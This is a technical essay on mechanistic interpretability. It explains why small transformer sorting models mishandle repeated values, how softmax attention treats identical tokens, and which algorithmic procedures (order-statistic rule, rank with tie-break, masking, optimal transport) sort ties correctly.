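Under teacher forcing, the only error is at position 5. At position 6, the model has to step from 3 to 5, which it was trained to do.

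In free-running generation, the model supplies its own 5 at position 6 and then has to predict what follows the largest value. Training never covered this case, because in a list of three distinct values the largest appears in the sorted half only at position 7, where the loss doesn't count the prediction.

The output at position 6 depends on how the model divides its attention among the tokens in view, which are three 3s, two 5s and the separator. Training lowered the scores of values at or below the current one relative to larger values. It didn't require any particular order among those lower values, because a larger value was in view at every scored step. The full output is 3, 5, 5 if the 5s receive most of the attention and 3, 5, 3 if the 3s do.

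For the same reason, the rule doesn't predict what the model will do when the largest value in a list is repeated. On [3, 5, 5], the model outputs the first 5 correctly and then has nothing larger to attend to. If it then attends to the 5s, it will produce the correct list by accident. A tester who tried only lists like this could wrongly conclude that the model handles repeated values.

### What accuracy per prediction hides

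Researchers often score sorters by the share of individual predictions that are correct. Under teacher forcing, a model that follows the next-larger rule does well on this score even if it fails on every tie. Its first prediction is right, and each later one is right whenever the correct output is larger than the one before it. For a list of $n$ items with $d$ distinct values, the model gets $d$ of its $n$ predictions right, or more if it happens to handle repeats of the largest value correctly.

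For ten values drawn independently from 0 to 50, the expected number of different values is

$$51\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{50}{51}\right)^{10}\right) \approx 9.16.$$

The model would therefore get about 92% of its predictions right but correctly sort only about 39% of the lists, those without repeated values. A reader who saw only the 92% could easily mistake the model for one that is slightly undertrained.

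The same model can score very differently under teacher forcing and free-running generation. On the list [1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9], it makes one mistake under teacher forcing, after the first 1, and scores 90%. When it runs freely, it outputs 1 through 9 in order and then an undefined tenth value. The second through ninth outputs are each one place too early, so the score is 10%, or 20% if the tenth value happens to be 9. If the repeated value were 8 instead of 1, the same fault would displace only the 9.

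Accuracy per prediction also overstates how well a model sorts when its errors have nothing to do with ties. Gatmiry and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.89 for 32 consecutive integers, averaged over the 31 steps within the run, so a model makes about 3.4 errors per list. If the errors were independent, fewer than 3% of the lists would be fully correct.

The mean loss would show a failure on ties more clearly. A model that gives the second 3 a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 on that prediction, several hundred times the losses that Urdshals and Urdshals measured in the common regions. One such prediction in a list of ten raises that list's mean loss by about 1.4.

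### When a tie could produce extra copies

The next-larger rule predicts that the model outputs too few copies of a repeated value, but the attention pattern Qi and Zhong measured suggests it could sometimes output too many. Their model attends more to the current value than to values at least 6 larger. With ten values from 0 to 14, a gap of 7 or more between one value and the next larger one is possible only if the list contains a tie, so the distinct lists never tested the model on such gaps.

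In the list [0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14], the nearest larger value after the first 3 is 10, which is 7 away. If the model attends to the 3s instead, the OV circuit copies them and the model outputs a second 3, which is correct but for the wrong reason. The current token is then 3 again, with one more 3 in view. Each copy receives its own share of the attention, so the total attention on 3s has grown at the step where the model should output 10.

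| Behaviour | Free-running output |
| --- | --- |
| Correct sort | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| Next-larger rule | 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, undefined |
| Attention stays on the current value | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Nobody appears to have tested this, and there are reasons to doubt it. At a gap of exactly 6 the attention already favours the current value, and the model still outputs the right one. Its output must therefore depend on something besides which token gets the most attention. One candidate is the direct path from the current token to the logits, which the QK and OV tables leave out. In the notation used for the one-layer model, the logit of a token $t$ at position $i$ is

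$$(x_i W_U)_t + \sum_j A_{ij}\,(x_j W_V W_O W_U)_t.$$

The first term doesn't involve attention. In lists of distinct values, the current value is never the correct next output, so training may have made this term strongly negative for that value. This penalty would explain the success at a gap of 6, and it would also make extra copies less likely at larger gaps. The slight preference for larger values near the end of the list could also break a run of 3s.

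Teacher forcing can separate the two kinds of error, even though both give a score of 90% on this list. A model that drops the repeated value predicts 10 after the first 3. A model that stays on the current value correctly predicts the second 3, but then predicts a third 3 instead of 10. The list [0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14], which has the same jump from 3 to 10 but repeats 0 instead of 3, would show whether the gap alone is enough to cause the second error. If the model still predicts another 3 before the jump, the cause is the size of the gap, and the tie matters only because it makes room for a gap.

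## What identical tokens do to softmax attention

After a model sorting [3, 3, 5] outputs its first 3, it can attend to three 3s and one 5. The next-larger rule requires only that a 5 score higher than a 3. But softmax gives each token its own weight, so the three 3s together get three times the weight of a single 3.

Suppose $m$ identical tokens each have the score $s$, and let $R$ be the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over all other visible tokens. The joint weight of the copies is

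$$A_m = \frac{m\,e^{s}}{m\,e^{s} + R} = \frac{e^{s + \ln m}}{e^{s + \ln m} + R}.$$

The OV circuit turns each of a token's $m$ copies into the same vector, so the head's output is exactly what it would be with one copy whose score was $\ln m$ higher. The increase is 0.69 for two copies, 1.39 for four and 2.30 for ten, whatever else is in the list.

Engineers rely on the same identity when they compress a transformer's input. *Token Merging* (2022) speeds up image models by combining similar tokens. A merged token would normally get only one token's share of attention, which is too small by a factor of about $m$, as *SelKV* (2026) explains for language models. Token Merging corrects this by adding the logarithm of the number of merged tokens to the score, as *MergeTok* (2026) describes. The merged token then has the same influence as separate identical copies, according to *Prune-and-Merge*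 (2026).

If the scores of the $m$ copies differ but lie between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$, the copies act like one token with a score between $s_{\min} + \ln m$ and $s_{\max} + \ln m$. In Qi and Zhong's model for distinct lists, the position of the attended token barely changed its score, so the shift there should be about $\ln m$.

After the model outputs a 3 from a distinct list, it can attend to two 3s. On [3, 3, 5], it can attend to three after outputting the first 3 and four after outputting the second. Compared with training, the repeat raises the joint score of the 3s by $\ln(3/2) \approx 0.41$ and then by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the 3s would have had 1% of the attention without the repeat, the increase of $\ln 2$ gives them about 2%, and the model still outputs 5. As in the earlier example with a jump from 3 to 10, attention to the 3s grows just when the model should stop outputting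 them.

### A repeated value can crowd out a single one

The shift can also affect values that the model has not reached yet. Take the list [3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7] after the model has output 3. The head prefers the nearest larger value, so the 5 has a higher score than each 7. The four 7s together still get more attention than the 5 if

$$4\,e^{s_7} > e^{s_5}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad s_5 - s_7 < \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

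If the model then outputs 7, it has skipped a value that occurs only once, which never happens under the next-larger rule. A list of ten values that contains a 3 and a 5 can contain at most eight 7s, so a score gap above $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ prevents this error.

More attention on the 7s doesn't guarantee a wrong output, because the OV circuit can correct for it. In the invented example used earlier for McDougall's close values, $y$ had 40% of the attention and the larger $z$ had 60%, yet the model correctly predicted $y$. If the list contains $z$ twice, the weights are in the ratio 0.4 to 1.2, so $y$ gets 25% and the two copies of $z$ get 75%:

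$$\text{logit of } y: \; 0.25 \cdot 10 + 0.75 \cdot 4 = 5.5, \qquad \text{logit of } z: \; 0.75 \cdot 10 - 0.25 \cdot 3 = 6.75.$$

One extra copy is enough to make the model skip $y$, so lists of close values with a repeated larger one are a good place to look for this error.

Crowding-out is a prediction from the formula, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on a sorting model. The single-layer sorters that Gatmiry and colleagues analysed offer some indirect support, because they gave appreciable weight to about 3.6 tokens on average. Attention would be more concentrated if the score gaps were 1.39 or more, since each value would then get at most a quarter of the weight of the one before it.

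Something similar happens in a large language model, though probably not for this reason alone. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a single zero. When the string reached a length of about 300, the model began to answer "one". It did considerably better when the zero came first and it was asked for the first digit. The $\ln m$ shift is the same in both cases, so it does not explain the difference, which Barbero and colleagues attribute to the causal mask. The mask gives information from early tokens more paths to the final prediction.

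### Why a list of copies hides its length

If all visible tokens are identical, $R = 0$ and the copies have a joint weight of 1 for every $m$, so the head's output is the same for one 3 as for ten 3s.

Softmax attention takes an average, but counting needs a sum. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by repeating a whole input. Without positional embeddings, an attention layer gives the same output at the end of [3, 5] as at the end of [3, 5, 3, 5]. The output can therefore reflect that half the tokens are 5s, but not how many 5s there are.

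A single occurrence of a different token lets attention recover the number of copies, $m$. If this reference token has the same score as each copy, the copies' combined share of attention is $m/(m+1)$.

| Copies | Shift $\ln m$ | Share of attention on the copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.800 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.909 |

The signal is weak for large counts, because going from $m$ to $m+1$ copies changes the share by only $1/((m+1)(m+2))$. Suppose one output token should lead another by 1 logit at nine copies and trail it by 1 at ten. The difference between their logits has to change by 2 while the share changes by 0.009, so moving all the attention from the reference token to the copies would have to change the difference by 220 logits. Separating one copy from two by the same margins would require only 12 logits.

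A higher score for the reference token helps. The best choice makes the step from $m$ to $m+1$ copies equal to

$$\frac{1}{\left(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{m+1}\right)^2} \approx \frac{1}{4m}.$$

Going from nine to ten copies changes the reference token's attention weight by at most 0.026, and a change that large requires the reference token to outscore each copy by about 2.25. The score that maximizes the change depends on the number of copies, $m$.

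With many copies, rounding also becomes a problem. Barbero and colleagues prove that repeating a sequence's last token once more changes the model's final vector by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows, provided that positional information fades with distance. In the language model Gemma 7B, the vectors for two strings of ones that differed by a single 1 were nearly indistinguishable at machine precision from a length of about 50. Lists of ten numbers are much too short for this effect to explain a sorter's failure on ties.

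### What separates one copy from another

Attention with neither positional information nor a mask gives identical tokens identical outputs. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that reordering the input of such a model reorders its outputs in the same way. Swapping two 3s leaves the input unchanged, so the outputs at their positions must be equal at every layer. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) proves the same for a single unmasked layer and concludes that only position can distinguish identical tokens.

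A causal mask removes this symmetry because each position can attend to a different part of the sequence, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) reports that a six-layer causal model learned three-digit addition almost perfectly with or without positional encodings, even though addition depends on the order of the digits.

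The mask has no effect until a different token appears, though. In [3, 3, 5], the first 3 attends to one 3 and the second attends to two, but the average of two identical vectors is the same vector. Without positional embeddings, these two 3s stay identical at every layer. If the sequence began with a start token that had the same attention score, the 3s would receive 1/2 of the attention at the first 3 and 2/3 at the second, so the two positions would get different vectors.

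In the sorting format, the separator comes after the unsorted list, so it can serve as a reference token only in the sorted half. If all scores were equal, the 3s would receive 3/5 of the attention at the first output 3 and 4/6 at the second. The mask can therefore separate the two output 3s, but not the two input 3s.

The causal sorters also have positional embeddings, which affect both the attention scores and what the head copies. Many language models instead use rotary embeddings, which affect only the scores. The head may then attend more to one copy than another, but it receives the same vector from each. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that, as a result, when $n$ copies of a token follow a fixed opening, the vector at the last copy approaches that of the token alone as $n$ grows. The paper reports this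 convergence within 500 repetitions in the first attention layer of the language model LLaMA-2.

### A trained model that tells copies apart and ignores their number

Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), the May puzzle in its monthly series, provides a trained model with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and 9,600 parameters. The model has a causal mask but no positional embeddings. Its input is ten tokens drawn from the symbols a to j, placed between a start token and an answer token. At the answer token, the model predicts how many different symbols occurred, so five b's must add no more to the count than one.

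The solution in *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* describes a circuit in which each of the four second-layer heads handles its own group of symbols. When one head's output was replaced with its average, accuracy fell to 0% on sequences that contained that head's symbols and stayed at 100% on the others.

The first of these heads detects only b. It attends entirely to b if there is one and entirely to the start token otherwise. Attending to b instead of the start token raises the predicted count by 1. Several b's share the same full weight, so they have the same effect as one. The $\ln m$ shift has almost no effect when attention is this concentrated. If b's score is 10 higher than the start token's and all other tokens have negligible weight, one copy gets 0.99995 of the attention and ten copies together get 0.999995. Another head detects f in much the same way, except that it attends to g,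 d or h when there is no f.

Each first-layer head responds to one of the symbols a, h, d and g. Once that symbol has appeared, nearly every later token attends to it and receives a mark for it. In the sequence a, h, a, the first a carries only the mark for a, while the second carries the marks for a and h, so the two copies enter the second layer with different vectors. A second-layer head then reads these marks from a late position, where they have accumulated. Forcing it to read the last position not occupied by b or f gave perfect accuracy, while forcing it to read the first gave an accuracy of 0.002.

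By default, one second-layer head attends from the answer token to the start token, which pushes the prediction towards a low count. The remaining symbols, c, e, i and j, each weaken this attention by adding a vector to the answer token. The start token's score falls from 19.2 when none of the four is present to 3.6 when all are, and each one raises the predicted count by about 1.

This model is a counterexample to the claim that attention can't distinguish copies without positional embeddings. But its task required it to ignore the number of copies, which a sorter has to preserve, so it isn't an example of counting them.

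### Counting copies in small transformers

In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied models that predict how often each token in a list occurs, so [A, B, D, D, B, B] should give [1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3]. Their main experiments used lists of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32. The models had one attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, with no mask or positional embeddings.

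If a start token precedes the list and the embedding has at least as many dimensions as the alphabet has symbols, the feed-forward layer needs only one hidden neuron. The start token serves as the reference, and the neuron computes the count from the start token's share of attention. One trained model with two hidden neurons reached 99.9% accuracy, and its attention to the start token also varied with the count.

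Without a start token, softmax models came close to perfect accuracy only when the embedding dimension and the hidden layer were both at least about as large as the alphabet. Behrens and colleagues attribute this to softmax normalisation. The attention weights always add up to 1, so any component that all the tokens share has the same strength after averaging, whatever the counts. The feed-forward layer therefore has to read each symbol's share separately, with one neuron per symbol. This can work without a start token because every list has ten tokens, so the shares determine the counts. Without softmax, a single hidden neuron was enough even with no start token, which supports their explanation.

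Yehudai and colleagues asked how the difficulty of counting copies grows with the length of the list and the size of the vocabulary. In one of their constructions, the last token attends only to its $c$ copies, including itself, so each gets a weight of $1/c$. A positional tag on the last token carries this number to the feed-forward layer, which has to turn $1/c$ into $c$. They prove that the layer's size must grow in proportion to the list's length to do this accurately. In their other construction, every token gets equal attention and the average contains a separate component for each symbol. This construction needs at least as many dimensions as symbols to keep the symbols from interfering with one another.

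They also trained models with embedding dimensions of 16 to 64 on lists of 50 to 200 tokens. The error rose steadily with vocabulary size until the models did no better than guessing, which took a larger vocabulary when the embedding dimension was larger. Behrens and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly perfect models with fewer dimensions than symbols. Their lists were shorter, and since a count is a whole number, a little interference doesn't change the answer. Longer lists leave less room for interference, so the two findings are compatible.

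The best architecture for counting is harder to establish. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that models with one or two layers struggled to count beyond their training range. Models with four layers succeeded, but different forms of counting required different positional embeddings. In the Polymathic AI Collaboration's *Contextual Counting* (2024), causal models without positional embeddings were the most accurate. Their performance outside the training distribution depended closely on which tokens they used as a bias term, much like the reference token above. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can express even conditions that compare polynomials of token counts, but the proof doesn't show that training will find suitable weights.

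*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) studies the task closest to sorting tied values. The model receives a run of identical tokens followed by an end marker, and must then output the same number of copies of a different token before stopping. Transformers without positional encodings learned to recompute what they needed from the earlier tokens at each step. A model sorting [3, 3, 5] must likewise decide after each 3 it outputs whether to output another, but its task is harder because the input and output 3s are the same token.

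The published sorters are small, but a lack of dimensions probably isn't what stops them from registering ties. The Urdshals model has 52 tokens and vectors of length 96, so each token could have its own direction. However, it lacks the feed-forward layer that the histogram models use to read the count. The Bau Lab model manages without one, but it has two attention layers, while the Urdshals model has one.

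## Procedures that give each value its right number of copies

To sort [3, 3, 5], a procedure has to use more than the input list and the last value it output, since these are the same after the first 3 as after the second. Below, $k$ is the number of values already output, so the next output is the $k$-th smallest value, counting from zero.

### Comparing counts

The most direct way to fix the next-larger rule is to add a check. If the output has fewer copies of the last value than the input does, the sorter repeats that value. Otherwise it moves on to the next larger value.

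| $k$ | Last value | Copies in input | Copies in output | Next output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | – | – | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The check needs separate counts of a value's copies in the unsorted half and in the sorted half. When list lengths vary, the total number of 3s so far can't replace these two counts, as the earlier comparison of [3, 3, 5] with [3, 3, 3, 5] showed. A causal model has to distinguish the copies in one half from those in the other, and they differ only in position.

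Two attention heads could do it, with the separator as the reference token. One head attends equally to the separator and to the input copies of the current value, and raises that value's logit. The other attends equally to the separator and to the output copies, and lowers the same logit. With $m_{\text{in}}$ copies in the input and $m_{\text{out}}$ in the output, the net effect is proportional to

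$$\frac{m_{\text{in}}}{m_{\text{in}}+1} - \frac{m_{\text{out}}}{m_{\text{out}}+1} = \frac{m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}}}{(m_{\text{in}}+1)(m_{\text{out}}+1)}.$$

This quantity is positive while another copy is due and zero afterwards. For [3, 3, 5], it is 1/6 after the first 3 and 0 after the second. For the last of nine copies it is only 1/90, so the model has to set its threshold very precisely. The model would also need another head to find the next larger value.

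### Counting the larger elements

Qi and Zhong propose a correction that never counts copies of the current value. Let $t$ be the last output and $G(t)$ the number of input elements greater than $t$. The sorter moves on to the smallest element greater than $t$ if

$$G(t) \ge n - k,$$

and otherwise outputs $t$ again. The right-hand side is the number of places still to fill. If there are enough larger elements to fill them all, no copy of $t$ can still be due.

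| $k$ | $t$ | $G(t)$ | $n-k$ | Next output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A comment in their code warns that the inequality can't be strict. To see why, let $r$ be the number of copies of $t$ still due. As long as the output so far is correct, everything still to come is either a copy of $t$ or larger than $t$, so

$$n - k = G(t) + r.$$

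$G(t)$ is therefore at most $n-k$, with equality exactly when $r = 0$. With a strict inequality, the sorter would never move on, and after outputting a 3 it would keep outputting 3s to the end of the list.

The rule also has to count every copy of each larger element. On [3, 5, 5], after the first 3, two larger elements remain for two places, so the sorter moves on to 5. If the two 5s counted as one, the comparison $1 \ge 2$ would fail, and the sorter would output 3, 3, 5, with a second 3 that the input doesn't contain.

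Qi and Zhong's code declares the input list as a "set", but they clearly mean a multiset. A literal set would also remove the repeats from $n$. On [3, 3, 5], the list length would become 2, the comparison after the first 3 would be $1 \ge 1$, and the procedure would skip to 5, as the next-larger rule does.

The rule can also assign a score to each vocabulary entry, which is closer to what a transformer produces. With a large constant $B$, an entry $v$ above $t$ gets $B$ times the number of input elements that are at least $v$, plus $v$. An entry at or below $t$ gets $B(n-k) + v$. For [3, 3, 5] and $B = 100$, the scores are as follows:

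| Entry | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $k=1$ | 202 | **203** | 104 | 105 | 6 |
| $k=2$ | 102 | 103 | 104 | **105** | 6 |

When two entries have equal counts, the added $v$ puts the larger one first. This is why 5 ranks above 4, which isn't in the list, and above 3 as soon as their counts are equal.

This rule needs the list length and the current position, but it doesn't need to separate the two halves of the sequence. Every token in the sorted half is at most $t$, so any token greater than $t$ must be in the unsorted half.

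### The order-statistic rule

A sorter can also ignore its earlier outputs and compute the $k$-th smallest value directly. Qi and Zhong define

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min(0,\, a_i - x), \qquad f_k(x) = f(x) + (k + \tfrac12)\,x,$$

and the $k$-th element of the sorted list is the $x$ that maximizes $f_k$. For [3, 3, 5] the values are as follows.

| $x$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
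| $f(x)$ | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −7 |
| $f_0(x)$ | 1 | **1.5** | 0 | −1.5 | −4 |
| $f_1(x)$ | 3 | **4.5** | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| $f_2(x)$ | 5 | 7.5 | 8 | **8.5** | 8 |

The slopes explain why this works. The term $\min(0, a_i - x)$ is flat as long as $x$ is below $a_i$ and has slope −1 above it. So the slope of $f$ at $x$ is minus the number of elements below $x$, and

$$\text{slope of } f_k \text{ at } x \;=\; k + \tfrac12 - \#\{i : a_i < x\}.$$

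Let $a_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th smallest element. When $x$ is to the left of $a_{(k)}$, at most $k$ elements lie below $x$, so the slope is at least ½. When $x$ is to the right, at least $k+1$ elements lie below $x$, so the slope is at most −½. The function therefore rises until $a_{(k)}$ and falls after it, so $a_{(k)}$ is its only maximum.

This argument does not require the elements to be distinct. A repeated value makes $f$ bend more sharply at that value. At $x = 3$ the slope of $f$ drops from 0 to −2, which is enough to keep the maximum at 3 for both $k = 0$ and $k = 1$.

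Repeated values also don't make the closest decisions any closer than they are on a list of distinct values. If $j$ elements are at or below the smaller of two neighbouring distinct values in the sorted list, the slope of $f_k$ between them is −½ when the last copy of the smaller value is due ($k = j-1$) and +½ when the first copy of the larger value is due ($k = j$). These slopes don't depend on how many copies each value has. For example, five 0s and five 1s leave the same half-unit margin at the change from 0 to 1 as a list of ten different numbers leaves between neighbours.

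Any constant strictly between 0 and 1 could replace the ½, but ½ makes the margins on the two sides equal. With 0 in its place, the function for $k = 2$ would be flat from 3 to 5 and couldn't choose among 3, 4 and 5. (Statisticians use the same function, up to sign and a constant, to find the quantile at level $(k+½)/n$.)

Attention can produce $f_k$ naturally. The row of the OV table for the number $a$ has to contain $\min(0, a - x)$ for every $x$, and the head has to attend equally to all input numbers. Two 3s then carry twice the weight of one, as the sum requires, though this doubling can disturb the next-larger rule. A start token or separator supplies the term in $x$ and has to receive more attention as $k$ grows. The softmax divides everything by a common total, so the same $x$ still scores highest.

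The rule needs the position and a way to exclude the sorted half from the sum, since the outputs would otherwise count as extra elements. It doesn't need the last value or the length of the list. Copies of the largest number in the vocabulary need not be counted. If no token exceeds 9, then $\min(0, 9 - x)$ is always 0, and the rule chooses 9 whenever the smaller elements have run out.

### Rank with a tie-break

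The procedures so far find which value belongs at the next position. A sorter could instead find where each element belongs by counting the elements smaller than it. That count alone sends both 3s to position 0, so *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) adds the number of equal elements that appear earlier in the input.

| Element | Smaller elements | Equal and earlier | Position |
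| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Of any two elements, exactly one now comes before the other, either by value or by position. The counts are therefore 0 to $n-1$ with no repeats, so every element gets its own place and the sort can't lose a copy. The sort is also stable.

Weiss and colleagues write the procedure in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the layers of a transformer. A "selector" is an idealised attention pattern in which each position either selects another or doesn't. One selector picks out the elements to count, an operation called selector_width counts them, and a second selector moves each element to its place.

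The compiler in *Tracr* does this counting with the start token as the reference token. But it doesn't accept Weiss and colleagues' tie-break, which selects an element if it is smaller, or if it is equal and earlier.

In the first layer, token and positional embeddings are added, so a token's score for a given query is the sum of a part that depends on its value and a part that depends on its position. Smaller elements have to count equally whether they stand before or after the query, so the positional part must be the same on both sides. But then equal elements before and after the query also get the same score, so a single head can't count the earlier ones and exclude the later ones. *Tracr* proves a general version of this limitation. Two heads can do it together, with one counting smaller elements and the other counting equal, earlier ones.

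The compiler takes a different route. In its library, which DeepMind (2022) released as code, the general sorting program changes the keys (the numbers to sort by) and then calls the program for unique keys. It replaces the key $a_i$ at position $i$, counted from zero, by

$$a_i + c\,\frac{i}{N},$$

where $N$ is the maximum list length and $c$ is a constant that the user supplies. With $c = 1$ and $N = 3$, the keys of [3, 3, 5] become 3, 3⅓ and 5⅔. The counts of smaller keys are 0, 1 and 2, and the output is 3, 3, 5. It is the same device that separated equal elements in the argument about sorting networks.

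The tie-break is safe only if $c$ is no larger than the smallest gap between different keys. The library's documentation describes $c$ as the minimum key value. This works in its example because the keys are whole numbers and the smallest is 1. For [5, 3, 3], though, the minimum is 3, and with $c = 3$ and $N = 3$ the new keys are 5, 4 and 5. The 5 and the last 3 now tie, so both go to position 1 and nothing goes to position 2.

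The version printed in the *Tracr* paper has a related error. It adds the whole index to each key and divides the result by the context length, which gives the list [4, 3] two equal keys. The paper describes the program as adding "a small multiple" of the index, which matches the released code but not the printed formula. The printed programs also compare keys with ≤ where the code uses <, so each element would count itself and land one place too far to the right.

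All these programs compute an element's rank at the element's own position, so that position must have access to the whole list. DeepMind's library therefore lists its sorting programs among those that work only without a causal mask.

Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers to sort lists of up to 100 tokens, drawn uniformly from an alphabet of 100. A list of 50 tokens is almost certain to contain a tie, and about 21% of its sorted tokens repeat the one before. The best two-layer model reached 99.96% accuracy, which would be impossible for a model that skipped repeats. In another experiment, with an alphabet of 52, they added a loss term that pushed the attention towards the pattern of the RASP program. That model got 99.0% of output tokens right, and its attention looked similar to the program's. By the argument above, a single first-layer head with added positional embeddings can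 only approximate that pattern.

The program uses two layers, but models with one layer did nearly as well, averaging 99.0%, or 99.9% with a second head. The one-layer models' attention was close to uniform. Weiss and colleagues think these models count how often each token occurs and work out the answer from the counts, as in bucket sort. On [3, 3, 5], two elements are at most 3 and three are at most 5, so positions 0 and 1 hold 3 and position 2 holds 5. Like the order-statistic rule, this method uses only the multiset of inputs and the position.

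### Marking used elements

Selection sort does not need to count the copies of a value, because it removes each element that it outputs. In *Neural Execution Engines*, Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020) built a transformer that removes elements with a mask. The mask has one entry per input element, which is 0 if the encoder may read the element and 1 if it must ignore it. At each step the network outputs the smallest readable number and a pointer to its position, and a small convolutional network uses the pointer to update the mask.

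| Step | Mask | Pointer | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 0 0 | first 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 | second 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 | 5 | 5 |

The unmasked elements are the remainder in selection sort's invariant. A tie causes difficulty only in the pointer. The model has no positional encodings, so two unmasked 3s have the same vector and get equal attention. If the network used those attention weights directly as the pointer, each 3 would get half, and the update would treat both alike. At test time, Yan and colleagues instead take the single position with the highest weight, which picks one 3 arbitrarily and leaves the other unmasked.

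The network, trained on lists of at most eight integers from 0 to 255, reportedly sorts lists of up to 100 with 100% accuracy. If the uniform part of the test lists consists of independent draws, practically every list of 100 contains a tie, so this result is good evidence that the mask handles ties. An ordinary transformer trained on the same lengths fell below 10% accuracy on lists of 100. Its attention blurred after about eight outputs, and it often predicted the same number repeatedly.

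The ordinary transformer sometimes output the wrong number of copies of a value even when sorting lists of eight distinct values. Given the integers from 237 to 244 in mixed order, one such model output 237 twice and omitted 239 and 241. Keeping track of which elements remain is therefore useful even when no value repeats.

A standard causal transformer has no mask it can write to. It could only reconstruct one from its earlier outputs, treating the first 3 in the output as having used up one 3 in the input, the second as having used up another, and so on. This requires the same comparison of counts described at the start of this section.

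These procedures give different outputs after a mistake, which could help a tester tell them apart. Suppose the second output for [3, 3, 5] is wrongly a 5.

| Procedure | Third output |
| --- | --- |
| Comparing counts | undefined, since no 5 is due and nothing is larger |
| Counting larger elements | 5, since no larger element is left to fill the last place |
| Order-statistic rule | 5, whatever came before |
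| Marking used elements | 3, the only element left |

The rank procedure isn't in the table because it produces all its outputs at once.

### Sorting as a matching problem

*In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* (Daneshmand, 2026) proves that a transformer with fixed weights can approximately sort lists of any length. The proof treats sorting as an optimal transport problem, in which the inputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are matched to the places $1, \dots, n$ so that the sum of the squared differences $(a_i - j)^2$ is as small as possible. Only the term $-2\,a_i j$ in the expanded square depends on the matching, so the sum is smallest when larger elements go in later places, which is sorted order.

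With ties, more than one matching has the smallest total squared difference between values and places. For [3, 3, 5], putting the 3s in places 1 and 2 gives a total of $4 + 1 + 4 = 9$ whichever 3 goes first. Putting the 5 in place 2 gives 13.

Daneshmand (2024), in *Provable optimal transport with transformers*, an earlier version of the work, gives the construction. It allows fractional matchings and adds an entropy term, with a strength $\lambda$, that favours spreading each element over several places. The resulting problem has exactly one solution. Exchanging the two 3s leaves the problem unchanged, so it must also leave the solution unchanged, and the 3s must therefore be spread in the same way. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the matching for [3, 3, 5] approaches

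$$P = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a row for each element and a column for each place. Each 3 goes half to place 1 and half to place 2. The values still come out right, because half of one 3 plus half of the other is 3. If the elements carried other data, such as a colour, both places would receive a blend of the two records. So a tie spoils the matching but not the sorted list of numbers. The procedure needs no tie-break for the same reason that a sorting network needs none: its output changes continuously with its input.

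Each layer in the construction uses two attention heads to carry out one step of gradient descent towards the matching, and extra input columns store the intermediate results. The error bound grows with $n^{3/2}$ and shrinks with the square root of the depth, so halving the bound takes four times as many layers. In one run, the network turned [0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.0] into [0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73], using the attention pattern of layer 2,000. The theorem applies only above a minimum depth of $64\,n^3 r\,e^{3r/\lambda}$, where $r$ measures how far the descent starts from the solution. With the experiments' $\lambda$ of 0.005, the minimum is far more than 2,000 layers unless $r$ is very small.

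The experiments, including one in which Daneshmand trained a 20-layer model, used random orderings of evenly spaced values, so they never included a tie. The mathematics implies that the construction handles ties, but the experiments did not test this. The outputs are also approximate, so they can leave the number of copies unclear. Outputs of 0.24 and 0.25, for example, could be two nearby values or two copies of one.

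### Whether a one-layer sorter has room for ties

We can learn little about the small models that seem to skip repeated values from a network with thousands of layers or one with a writable mask. The order-statistic rule is the best candidate for these small models, and we can check whether it fits into the two heads of the Urdshals model. We ignore layer normalisation here.

Let both heads give each of the ten input numbers a weight of 1, the separator a weight of $k + ½$, and the sorted half almost nothing. This requires scores that depend only on position: 0 for the inputs, and for the separator $\ln(k+½)$, which rises from −0.69 to 2.25 over the ten steps. If the OV row of a number $a$ is $\min(0, a-x)$ and the row of the separator is $x$, the heads contribute

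$$\frac{f(x) + (k+\tfrac12)\,x}{10 + k + \tfrac12}$$

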